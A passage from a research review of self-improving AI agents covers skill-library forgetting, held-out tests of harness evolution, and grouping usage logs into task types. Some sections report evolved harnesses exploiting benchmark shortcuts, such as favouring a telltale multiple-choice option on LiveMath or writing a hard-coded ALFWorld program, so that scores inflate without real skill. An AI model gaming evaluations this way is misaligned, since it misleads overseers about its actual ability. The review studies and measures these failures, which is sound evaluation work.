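The experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues concern query difficulty. Every query gets the same number of attempts in the basic loop, and none is rarer than another in the way that travel requests are rarer than meeting requests. Applying their results to an agent's common and rare requests is therefore an inference.

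Part of that inference follows from arithmetic alone. The office assistant had 45 meeting successes for every travel success because travel requests are both rarer and harder, and the two effects multiply. A task type that is rare but easy would make up roughly the same share of successes as of requests, and balancing by difficulty would not help it.

It is uncertain how fewer examples of a task type affect the agent's skill at it. Training on meetings might help the agent with travel requests, since both involve calendars and time zones, or it might hurt if the agent learned to treat every request as a booking. The difficulty experiments suggest that scarce training material limits progress, but they do not establish how far success on a rare task type would fall.

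### How a full library loses rare skills

An agent that stores skills or notes outside its weights can lose them through deletion. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, reports that simple retrieval can start to degrade somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills, so there is a practical reason to limit a library's size. When the library is full, the agent must choose which skill to delete before it adds a new one.

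When an agent's skill library is full, a common rule is to remove the skill with the fewest uses. Suppose the office assistant has room for 15 skills and holds 11 variants of scheduling, plus one skill for each of the other four task types. Over 1,000 requests, each scheduling skill gets about 55 uses, the spreadsheet skill 50 and the travel skill 30. When the agent writes a twelfth scheduling skill, the rule deletes the agent's only skill for rebooking travel, because use counts measure how often a request came in and not whether another skill could do the same job.

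Rules based on recent use can be even harsher. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) deletes a skill that the agent has not selected for five consecutive iterations. Its skill library serves a single research task, where five idle iterations are a reasonable sign that a skill is useless. In a mixed stream with one request per iteration, five consecutive requests would include no travel requests 86 percent of the time, but no meeting requests only 1 percent of the time. The system would probably delete a new travel skill before anyone needed it. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes protecting a skill during a trial period, then removing it only when there is enough evidence about its usefulness.

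In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent whose library held at most 30 skills and deleted the least-used ones. The agent worked through 500 algebra problems, then 500 in geometry and 500 in number theory, adding at most three skills at each update. They then tested the agent on up to 1,000 new problems in each subject. They compared the ordinary library with one that merged related skills and protected those that had been useful before.

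| Model and library | Algebra (first) | Geometry (second) | Number theory (last) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano, ordinary | 84.3% | 58.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, protected | 85.9% | 59.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary | 82.6% | 50.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, protected | 84.4% | 51.1% | 76.1% |

The protected library did better in all six comparisons, but by no more than 2.6 points. With 1,000 problems, chance alone could move a single difference by about two points if the two runs were independent. The largest gains were in number theory, which came last, so no later training could have displaced it. Protection against deletion therefore cannot fully explain the gains, and merging may have produced a better library.

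Adding to written memory caused a more direct loss. Yu and colleagues tested two models on three older subjects before and after adding notes from geometry, while the weights stayed fixed. Average accuracy on the older subjects fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent, but only to 83.3 percent when notes that had proved reliable were protected. The geometry notes came from just 30 problems, so accuracy fell without a long neglect of the older subjects.

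In another experiment, a customer service agent started with a workflow built for simple tasks and rewrote it to handle complex ones. A version that could change the workflow freely then solved 41.8 percent of the simple tasks, while a version that had to preserve the workflow's main behaviour solved 52.8 percent. The unrestricted version had added so many checks that it sometimes rejected valid actions. Its updates for complex tasks made it worse at simple ones, the reverse of the Matthew effect. In both cases, the updates favoured the tasks that prompted them at the expense of others.

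Yu and colleagues also derive how much a small update harms earlier tasks. If the agent starts at a point that is locally best for those tasks and takes a step of size η against the gradient g of the new tasks' loss, the loss on the old tasks rises by approximately

(η²/2) gᵀHg

H describes how sharply the old tasks' loss curves in each direction, so a small step in a sharply curved direction can do more damage than a large step in a flat one. The formula suits weights, which change gradually, but it is of little use for estimating the effect of deleting a skill, which happens all at once.

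These experiments concern the order of tasks, so applying them to frequency is again an inference. In the library experiment, algebra stops completely once geometry begins. The office assistant still gets travel requests, on average one in every 33, and each gives it a chance to relearn what it lost. But a rule that deletes quickly could make it start over each time.

### Libraries that grow without becoming more useful

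Edits, as well as deletions, can make a skill library less general. *SKILL-KD* (2026) examined the edit histories of skill libraries and found rules that had shifted to fit the latest case, useful skills that later edits had overwritten, and libraries that had filled up with incidental detail. One spreadsheet skill had grown to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells such as P6:Q6. Each rule recorded a real failure, but few would help with another spreadsheet.

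*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents turn experience into reusable skills. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and office work, ordered from easier to harder so that skills learned early could help later. Agents either kept their history and skills from task to task or started afresh each time. Keeping them raised the average reward in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

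The written skills contributed little to that gain. In six combinations, agents that started fresh scored 0.469 on tasks with valid outputs, agents that kept only their history and feedback scored 0.585, and agents that also maintained skills scored 0.582. Skills tended to help on tasks that required an exact answer and to hurt on open-ended tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have relied too heavily on earlier solution patterns. The weakest model, GPT-4o, built a larger skill library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used the skills less often.

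The benchmark measures progress along a planned sequence rather than the effect of rare requests. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully cover long-tail settings. Its results do show that the number of skills in a library is a poor measure of how much work the agent can do.

### How to see the narrowing

The simplest check is a histogram of stored experience, divided by task type and difficulty. Meetings would make up 64.4 percent of the office assistant's successful examples and travel 1.4 percent, compared with 60 and 3 percent of its requests. Travel's share of the examples would be slightly less than half its share of requests. The histogram should count distinct requests as well as examples, since padding can make one travel success look like eight. Dividing each type by difficulty matters because twelve travel successes could all be simple changes to direct flights.

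A histogram of examples does not show which skills the agent actually uses. For that, a tester can calculate the entropy of skill use,

H = −Σᵢ uᵢ log₂ uᵢ

where uᵢ is the share of all skill uses that went to skill i. If the agent uses one skill for everything, H is zero. If it uses n skills equally, H is log₂ n, so 2 to the power H can serve as an effective number of skills. The following example assumes that the office assistant uses one skill per request.

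| Pattern of use | Entropy | Effective number of skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| One skill for each of the five task types | 1.64 bits | 3.1 |
| Spreadsheet and travel skills gone, scheduling skill used instead | 1.21 bits | 2.3 |
| The same two skills gone, scheduling split equally among four near-copies | 2.57 bits | 5.9 |

The second row shows the fall in entropy a tester is looking for. In the third, the assistant has lost the same two skills, yet entropy is higher than at the start because the near-copies count as separate skills. Grouping skills by function before calculating H removes this error. Entropy also changes with the traffic, so the comparison requires the same set of requests each time, preferably with every task type equally represented. Yu and colleagues tracked how often the agent still used skills from earlier subjects, a related measure, and found that it declined in the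 ordinary library as new subjects arrived.

The last sign is that the agent solves a problem in fewer different ways. A tester can run the same request several times and count the distinct sequences of tool calls, or compare the length of solutions by difficulty, as Guo and colleagues did. Checking for varied wording is not enough, for the reasons given in the discussion of template collapse.

*Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gomoku, a board game won by getting five stones in a row. An agent based on Voyager, a system that writes its own library of skills, played 20 games with different random seeds, but the games followed only four sequences of moves. In all 20, the agent reached a position where it could win at once, blocked its opponent instead, and lost. The four sequences alone would not prove that learning had narrowed the agent's play,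 because some of the repetition comes from code that chooses moves deterministically, and an agent that repeated four winning games would have little reason to change.

Evaluators therefore have to compare variety and success across versions. Ban and colleagues did so for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own strategy code. One version chose an acceptable move in 70.5 percent of 1,756 board positions and won 19 of 20 games against the strongest opponent. The next version on the main line failed in 103 positions that its predecessor had handled and succeeded in no new ones. Its wins fell to nine, even though the score used to guide the system's evolution rose. The version after that lost another 29 positions, gained none, and won no games. This is one line of descent in one game, but the position-by-position comparison revealed losses that were not reflected in the system's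 own score.

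## What held-out tests of self-improving agents have found

The result of a held-out test depends on how much its tasks differ from the ones the agent practised. An agent can get better at the meeting requests it handled last week but not at new ones, or get better at new meeting requests but not at other tasks. In SelfImprove-Bench, Xu and colleagues have agents practise on text-based games, then test them on tasks that grow less similar to the practised ones in five steps.

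| Level | Test task | Comparisons in which the score rose |
|---|---|---:|
| G0 | A practised task, repeated | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | A new instance of the same game at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | A harder instance of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | A different game that relies on the same capability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A different game that relies on another capability | 5 of 8 |

The 18 comparisons come from three self-improvement methods on six games. ACE edits its playbook of notes, AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) revises prompts, tools and harness code, and Hyperagents can rewrite its whole program. The model's weights stay fixed. Only Hyperagents was given the G4 test. Each game relies mainly on exploration, reasoning or planning. Games are simpler than office work, but a generator can produce new instances at any chosen difficulty.

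The games have different scoring scales, so Xu and colleagues calculate how much of the available room for improvement, or headroom, an agent has closed. They call this the Headroom-Closed Index:

HCI = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

On new instances of a game called Sweepmine, Hyperagents improved from 0.086 to 0.205. The reference score there is about 1, so it closed 13 percent of the headroom, the gap between its starting score and the reference. This index becomes erratic when an agent starts close to the reference. AHE's drop from 0.903 to 0.728 on repeated tasks in one game gave an index of −179 percent. On new instances of the games Farm and Combat, the published scores imply that the reference is the best result among the three methods rather than perfect play, so Hyperagents' 100 percent on both means only that it came first.

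### Practised tasks, repeated

The eight falls on repeated tasks are compatible with the gains on new ones because the two levels cover different periods of learning. At G0, Xu and colleagues compare the agent that first attempted a task with the agent that meets it again later in the same run. From G1 upwards, they compare the first agent with the last. A fall at G0 suggests that a later update lowered a score the agent had already reached. In seven of the eight cases, the final agent still beat the original one on new instances of the same game. Some of the falls, such as one from 0.432 to 0.420, were small enough to be chance.

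Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, gave agents only tasks that their language model had failed three times in a row. The tasks came from a household simulator (ALFWorld), customer service, web navigation and online shopping. The researchers used ten language models and three systems, which store lessons as reasoning notes (ReasoningBank), a skill document (SkillOpt) or harness guidance (Evo-Harness). Each agent worked through the tasks in sequence and learned only from the runs that failed, without seeing any score or correct answer.

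After each update, the agent retried the failed tasks that had led to that update. On the web navigation tasks, between 3.5 and 15.4 percent of these retries succeeded, depending on the model and the site. Some of these successes may be due to luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 66 percent chance of failing it four times in a row, and could then succeed on a retry without having learned anything.

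Changing the harness may also be a worse way to solve a given task than trying again. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares the two on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with a budget of five attempts per task. Three models solved an average of 67.6 percent of the tasks in one attempt with the original harness, and 69.7 percent after AHE had updated the harness using test results. Making five separate attempts with the original harness and keeping any that passed the tests raised the average to 82.0 percent.

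The last figure depends on tests that can identify a correct answer, which an office assistant lacks for most requests. But even without tests, the model averaged 72.3 percent when it chose the best of its own five attempts, compared with 67.4 percent for harness updates and 68.2 percent for a single attempt with the original harness. A better harness has a cost advantage, because its owner pays for the search once, while repeated attempts cost extra on every request.

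The same paper found a large benefit from letting agents rewrite their harness in long games with unfamiliar rules. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it refined its play with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also rewrite the harness. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Every agent was limited to 2,000 actions. On five long simulation games, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The agents adapted to one game at a time, so these experiments don't show whether a harness built for one game helps with the next.

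### New tasks of the same kind

Most agents in SelfImprove-Bench improved on new instances, but by very different amounts. On new Combat instances, ACE went from 0.533 to 0.592 and AHE from 0.674 to 1.427.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports the clearest contrary result, an average held-out score of 63.2 percent both before and after harness evolution. Its last Terminal-Bench experiment used 45 tasks for search, 10 for validation and 34 for the held-out test. On the held-out tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3 to 64.5 percent, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4 to 53.0 percent.

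An earlier experiment in the paper suggests that the search had found little of value, although the paper attributes the result to shortcuts. When the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, single-attempt success rose by only 2.1 points on average. The held-out set was also too small to reveal a slight gain, because each of its 34 tasks counts for 2.9 points.

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, most agents ended level with or below where they started on held-out tasks. On a copy of Reddit, Qwen3.5-4B's success rate fell from 25.9 percent (seven of 27 tasks) to 7.4 percent (two tasks). A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, succeeded on 11.1 percent of its retries on the same site, while its held-out success fell from 55.6 to 48.1 percent. Some agents improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, whose online shopping score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 out of 100. Running the self-improvement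 loop for 800 household tasks instead of 200 did not produce sustained gains.

Of the stored lessons that annotators reviewed, between 25 and 53 percent gave the wrong cause for a failure, depending on the model and system. In one case, an agent had to find a statue and examine it under a desk lamp. It spent 20 of its 30 steps opening drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. The agent then saved a lesson recommending the same exhaustive search to future agents.

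Incorrect lessons were only part of the problem, because the correct ones were too closely tied to the steps of the task that had produced them. Zhao and colleagues removed every entry that the annotators could not verify and reran the tests. Success on the original failed tasks improved slightly in all five configurations, but in four of them the held-out score was still no higher than with no stored lessons.

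*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* reports the contrary result, from an experiment with much more varied practice. The starting harness is a 49-line program with a single command-line tool. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, then reads the records and rewrites its own harness. The benchmarks cover command-line work, general assistance, questions about office documents, bank customer service and software repair. The table shows the change in held-out success, in percentage points.

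| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +18.0 | +12.7 | +10.3 | 0.0 |
| GAIA2 | −0.3 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −15.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro | −1.1 | +6.9 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| τ³-Bench banking | +0.9 | +10.8 | −4.1 | −16.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +7.3 | −1.0 | +2.0 | −17.0 |
| Balanced mean | +5.0 | +5.3 | +1.9 | −9.2 |

The gains of about 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 have 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol average three independent runs, each of which gained more than 4.5 points. Both models ended about level with Codex and Claude Code, which are hand-built harnesses. These results are good evidence that updates can help with new tasks of several kinds at once.

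The gains were uneven across benchmarks. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from Terminal-Bench, and its scores on three of the other four benchmarks hardly changed. GLM-5.3-Flash improved slightly on average, even though its banking score fell by 4 points.

### Separating real improvement from shortcuts and extra computation

As the OfficeQA rule showed, a shortcut can pass a held-out test. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split a gain into three parts. They start with the scores of the original harness and the evolved one on the search set, then build two more versions for comparison. One is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example through extra attempts. The other is the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts switched off. If S is the score, the three parts are:

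Extra computation: T = S(original with more computation) − S(original)

Overfitting: O = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)

Remainder: G = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(original with more computation)

The three add up to the whole gain. An AI agent proposes how to match the computation and which parts of the harness count as shortcuts, and a human reviewer checks both decisions.

One harness raised a small Qwen model's score on 48 software repair tasks by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. It included a rule that discouraged large code changes, because successful repairs in the search set tended to be short. Switching off that rule reduced the gain by three tasks. The harness also used 44 percent more model calls than the original, and the original solved three more tasks when given an extra attempt at each. The remaining seven tasks came from changes that should help with software repair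 in general, such as a warning when an edit had not changed any file.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and improvement system. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54 percent of the gain and extra computation for 14 percent. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 cases. The overfitting figure is a lower bound because the audit can miss shortcuts, so the remaining share of the gain is an upper bound on general improvement. This upper bound can be far too high. For two software repair harnesses, the remaining share was 100 percent, yet both did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

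The results depended heavily on the benchmark. Extra computation mattered most on CREATE, a creativity test that rewards long lists of varied answers. One evolved harness called the model 20 times per question. Overfitting was the main factor on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this option is always the right answer. All three improvement systems found this pattern and added code or written instructions to favour that option.

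The held-out questions show the same pattern. With the evolved harness, the smallest Qwen model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with that option, but only 22 of the other 71. Anyone who did not know about the option would take its overall score of 60 percent as a sign of mathematical skill.

Held-out gains were usually modest when they did not come from shared patterns of this kind. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 combinations and less than half as large in eight, and four evolved harnesses did worse than the original. Choosing the harness by validation score helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in the other six.

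### Harder tasks and different tasks

In SelfImprove-Bench, some agents' advantages at the difficulty they had practised did not hold on harder instances. After practice on the game Farm, Hyperagents outscored AHE at the practised difficulty, 1.179 to 1.080, but trailed it on hard instances, 0.942 to 1.069. Before practice, AHE had led at both difficulties. On another game, MC, AHE improved from 0.505 to 0.720 at the practised difficulty, but its score on hard instances fell from 1.000 to 0.600. The hard score is probably based on very few tasks, since MC has a fixed set of only five evaluation tasks.

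Whether practice on one game improved performance on another depended on which game the agents practised and which method they used. Under all three methods, agents got better at Sweepmine after practising Hero but slightly worse at Hero after practising Sweepmine, although both games rely mainly on reasoning. With Hyperagents, practice on Combat closed 109 percent of the headroom on Farm, slightly more than practice on Farm itself. With AHE, the same practice on Combat made agents worse at Farm.

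The wording of the lessons that agents retained was a poor guide to their effect. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort 915 lessons by how widely they applied. It classified only 14.2 percent of the lessons from ACE and 7.8 percent of those from AHE as applying beyond a single game, yet agents using either method sometimes improved at games they had never practised.

Results on ALFWorld show how hard it is to judge transfer between task types. Ding and colleagues let agents practise three types of household chore, then tested them on those three and three more. For the smallest Qwen model, the improvement system wrote a 503-line program that never called the model. The program contained a table of where objects usually are and fixed procedures for heating, cooling and cleaning. It succeeded in 93.3 percent of the 120 held-out games, most of which involved chores outside the practice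 set.

Ding and colleagues count the entire search gain in this case as overfitting. They argue that the recipes match the simulator's exact wording and rules, and that Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the program, probably already knew this popular benchmark. If so, part of the system was already familiar with the unpractised chores. As with STeP's web addresses, the judgement depends on the agent's intended scope, and a customer who wanted a program only for ALFWorld chores would have no reason to object.

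*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more convincing case of transfer. Its system, AIDE², improves an agent that edits and tests code to do AI research. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of this agent and scored each working version on machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering. Each version had a fixed dollar budget per task, and AIDE² kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on data the agent never saw. It kept seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed over two years scored 0.749.

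Srikanth and colleagues then compared the original agent, two improved versions and the company's agent on four outside benchmarks. On all four, both improved versions beat the original, and the final version matched or beat the company's agent. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, the only benchmark outside the task families that had guided the selection. Both improved versions found nearly the same solution in all three runs, while the other two agents found a comparable one at most once.

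The weather result comes from a single task, so it is not enough evidence for a claim about unfamiliar work in general. The starting agent was also a simplified version of an existing product, and some of the gain may have restored what the simplification had removed. That cannot explain why the final version matched or beat the company's own agent. Two and four rewrites were accepted in two further runs, but the outside tests covered only agents from the main run. An independent test against agents from other companies would strengthen the result.

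The rewrites look general. The final agent alternates between several approaches when progress stalls, and it reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. On the outside benchmarks, the summary made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* reports an even larger gain on unfamiliar benchmarks, but nearly all of it comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a large collection of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks that the agent had not practised. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 34 to 90 percent, which accounts for 11.2 of those points. The mean gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

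The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and it crashed on 65 tasks because some searches printed tens of millions of characters. The evolved harness cut long outputs short and solved 57 of those tasks. This improvement carried over to a new benchmark, but it would not help an agent that already handled long outputs.

### A task type that the replay missed

The same study contains an example of the damage that matters most for rare requests. After the first five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol went through two more, mostly on tasks from a new benchmark, Claw-Eval. To protect its existing skills, each round also included 20 tasks the agent had already solved, spread evenly over the five original benchmarks. Performance on Claw-Eval's image and video tasks rose by 10.4 points.

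Performance on GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, fell from 47 to 38 percent. The last update had added a rule that made one category of GAIA2 task impossible to complete. None of the replayed tasks belonged to that category, so the replay did not reveal the problem. Sampling evenly across benchmarks did not guarantee that every task type within each benchmark was sampled. The loop also had no validation set and accepted any new version that ran without errors.

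### What could reconcile the results

Two of the conflicting studies are roughly comparable because both used Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both started from a harness with little more than a command-line tool and used separate tasks for the final test. The first found no average gain on 34 tasks, while the second found gains of 18 and 13 points on 29 tasks with its two stronger models. The second study used different models, drew practice tasks from five benchmarks instead of one, and gave the agent new tasks in every round. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

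Varied practice probably helps. In SelfImprove-Bench, Hyperagents scored 1.433 on new Combat instances after practising on random instances, but only 0.772 after practising repeatedly on the same one. In Hero, however, repeated practice on one instance gave a slightly better score on new instances of the same difficulty. Variety alone is also not enough. Zhao and colleagues balanced their practice tasks by type or category and still found little transfer, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9 points with the same varied tasks that helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

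Luna's losses suggest that the strength of the model matters. Luna added code that deleted old messages when a conversation became too long. This sometimes deleted the user's request, which made runs take longer. Luna concluded that it was wasting time on useless attempts and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 to 48,000 characters. The share of its runs that timed out rose from 6 to 31 percent. In both model families, the stronger model gained more from rewriting its own harness. But a strong model is also good at finding shortcuts. When Claude Opus 4.8 improved its own harness for LiveMath, Ding and colleagues attributed all of the 48.6-point gain to overfitting.

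The kind of feedback also matters. AIDE² kept rewrites based on their scores on private data, while the agents in the failure-only study never learned whether they had succeeded. Zhao and colleagues tested three ways to give Qwen3.5-27B more information. Official scores and explanations helped a little, as did letting the agent go back and investigate a failure. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more, but those runs came from tasks the agent could already do reliably, so the difference may partly reflect the choice of tasks. The result is still discouraging for rare requests, because an agent has few successful runs to learn from on tasks that are both rare and hard.

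Extra computation could explain part of some gains, but not those of AIDE², which gave every version the same budget. Its gains must come from using that budget better. The multi-benchmark study applied the official time limits but did not match the number of model calls, and its harness for GPT-5.6 Sol included an extra review of finished work. Matching the computation, as Ding and colleagues do, would show how much of its 5-point gain came from the extra computation.

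How much an agent can improve also depends on its starting point. In the multi-benchmark study, almost all of the improvement with GPT-5.6 Sol came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. With GLM-5.3, more than half of the gain came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly, so repairing an unfinished harness explains only part of the improvement. An office assistant that has been in use for a year has probably lost its obvious faults already, so it would probably improve less than the agents in these experiments.

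### Request frequency remains untested

None of these six studies isolated the effect of how often each type of task is requested. The multi-benchmark study drew 12 tasks from each benchmark in every round, Zhao and colleagues balanced their streams, and SelfImprove-Bench changed the difficulty and variety of practice tasks. The results show that updates can harm tasks outside the practice set, and the GAIA2 case shows how a gap in the sample can allow this harm. However, the studies did not measure how much more an agent loses on a task type that makes up 3 percent of its requests than on one that makes up 20 percent.

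To measure the effect of task frequency, a researcher could run the same loop twice from the same starting agent, with the same task types and the same total number of tasks. One run would receive equal numbers of each type, and the other would receive mostly meetings and email. The researcher would then test both final agents on the same held-out tasks and compare their results for each type. Each run would need to be repeated several times, because a single lucky or harmful update could otherwise decide the result.

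## Listing the task types an agent must handle

Before testing an agent, its owner needs a list of the task types it is supposed to handle. Most of the list can come from logs of past requests and what the agent did with them. These logs show uses that nobody planned for, but they contain little about tasks that are rare, seasonal or badly handled.

### From logs to groups

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts conversations with its chatbot. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 short conversations this way costs about $49 at 2024 prices. An agent's trajectories are usually longer, so they would cost more to process.

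An office assistant's logs contain names, salaries and medical appointments, so removing private data comes first. Clio's summarising model has instructions to leave such details out. A language model audited the results for 5,000 conversations and found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. That still leaves 75 summaries with private information, so the owner should restrict access to the summaries as well as the raw logs.

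Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, which protects privacy but can remove rare task types. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum size. In a sample of 1,000 requests to the office assistant, the 30 travel requests would fall below that minimum and be left off the list. In a sample of 10,000, only types that make up less than 0.5 percent of requests would be removed. The owner could also let a few authorised people review the small groups. Similarly, Anthropic drops the size limit in safety investigations and restricts who can see the results.

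Each summary should state what the user wanted done. Reviewers judged 93 percent of Clio's summaries of randomly chosen conversations accurate. The main fault was that they sometimes left out requests from long conversations on several topics. An employee who asks for three meetings and then a new flight could be counted only as a scheduling user. Splitting sessions into separate requests before summarising them prevents this, as long as the summariser still has enough context to interpret a request such as "do the same for Friday".

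To group the summaries, an embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then looks for k centres that minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of summary i and c(xᵢ) is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

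Every request counts equally in that sum, so k-means favours common requests just as the traffic-weighted mean does. Suppose one extra centre could either split 600 meeting requests into two groups or give 30 travel requests their own group. Splitting the meeting requests reduces the sum more, unless the average reduction per travel request is over 20 times the average reduction per meeting request. The travel requests can therefore end up in another group. Clio uses up to thousands of groups, which makes this less likely, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can still group rare topics badly. A tester can ask for more groups than the final list needs, merge them by hand, and read the requests farthest from their nearest centre.

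Grouping by topic can also merge requests that need different tools. "Move Thursday's Berlin meeting" and "Rebook my flight, the Berlin meeting has moved" are about the same event, but one needs a calendar and the other an airline's booking site. The wording of the summarising prompt determines which requests end up close together, so the tester can ask for the desired outcome and required systems instead of the topic.

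The summary should name the tools the request needs, not those the agent happened to use. Otherwise, an update that made the agent switch tools would move requests from one type to another, and the success rates before and after would cover different work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, avoids this problem with a classifier that sorts requests by the outcome the user asked for and ignores incidental tool use.

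A model then reads some summaries from each group and writes a title. For random conversations, Clio's reviewers found 99 percent of the titles accurate. In the groups they checked, an average of 3 percent of the conversations did not clearly belong. Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio matched 94 percent to the right one. This result is weaker evidence for rare types, because the topics had almost 1,000 conversations each on average and Clio received the list of topics for the final matching step.

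A manual check should cover the same number of requests from every group. If 2 percent of the 600 meeting requests were put in the travel group by mistake, they would make up 12 of its 42 requests. A random check of 100 requests from the whole log would include only about one of those 12.

### How uneven real use is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans, so the study does not cover business subscriptions.

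Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, sorts conversations much more finely. The January 2026 report counted over 3,000 different work tasks, and the ten most common made up 24 percent of the sampled conversations on Claude.ai. Among business customers who connect their own software to Claude through its API, the ten most common tasks made up 32 percent. By February, the top ten's share on Claude.ai had fallen to 19 percent. The June report (Anthropic, 2026) classified conversations in chat and in the agent product Cowork by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent.

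| Product and period | Largest groups | Combined share |
|---|---|---:|
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to July 2025 | 3 broad topics | nearly 80% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 10 of over 3,000 tasks | 24% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | 10 most common tasks | 19% |
| Claude API, November 2025 | 10 most common tasks | 32% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | 3 of over 30 kinds of output | 43% |

Broad categories always look more concentrated than fine ones, so the gap between 80 and 24 percent does not mean that people use ChatGPT for a narrower range of work. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* gives figures for Claude use in Uruguay at two levels of detail. The largest specific use, homework, made up 7.7 percent of conversations, while the largest occupational category, computing, made up 25.9 percent.

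The fine classification contains many rare tasks. If ten tasks make up 24 percent of conversations and about 3,000 others share the rest, each of those 3,000 averages roughly one conversation in 4,000.

Agents have so far worked mostly on software. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, studied Codex use up to June 2026 and found that software production was the largest area of work among individual users, external organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Full-stack engineers were the largest group, at 18 percent of users in organisations and 21 percent of individual users. People doing mainly legal or policy work made up 0.6 percent of each group. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 published tools for agents and found that 67 percent were for software and IT. That figure reflects what developers chose to build, though, and agents may rarely use many of the tools.

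Shares also depend on the unit a study counts. Among engineers in outside organisations, Codex produced 26.8 percent of the average person's output from Codex and ChatGPT, but 88.3 percent of the engineers' combined output, because a minority used Codex heavily. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled Claude's responses instead of whole conversations, which gave long conversations more weight. For the office assistant, counting requests gives the shares used in the traffic-weighted mean, while counting the people who make each type of request shows how many would notice if the assistant got worse at it.

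These studies also leave out some of the less common requests. Johnston and colleagues calculate task shares without the requests their classifier labelled "other". That category is worth checking closely in an agent owner's logs, because it may contain task types missing from the list.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. In the June report, personal use of Claude rose from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier Economic Index reports used seven-day samples, which can easily miss seasonal work. An office assistant's logs should cover a full year if possible, so that they include the annual accounts and the budget round.

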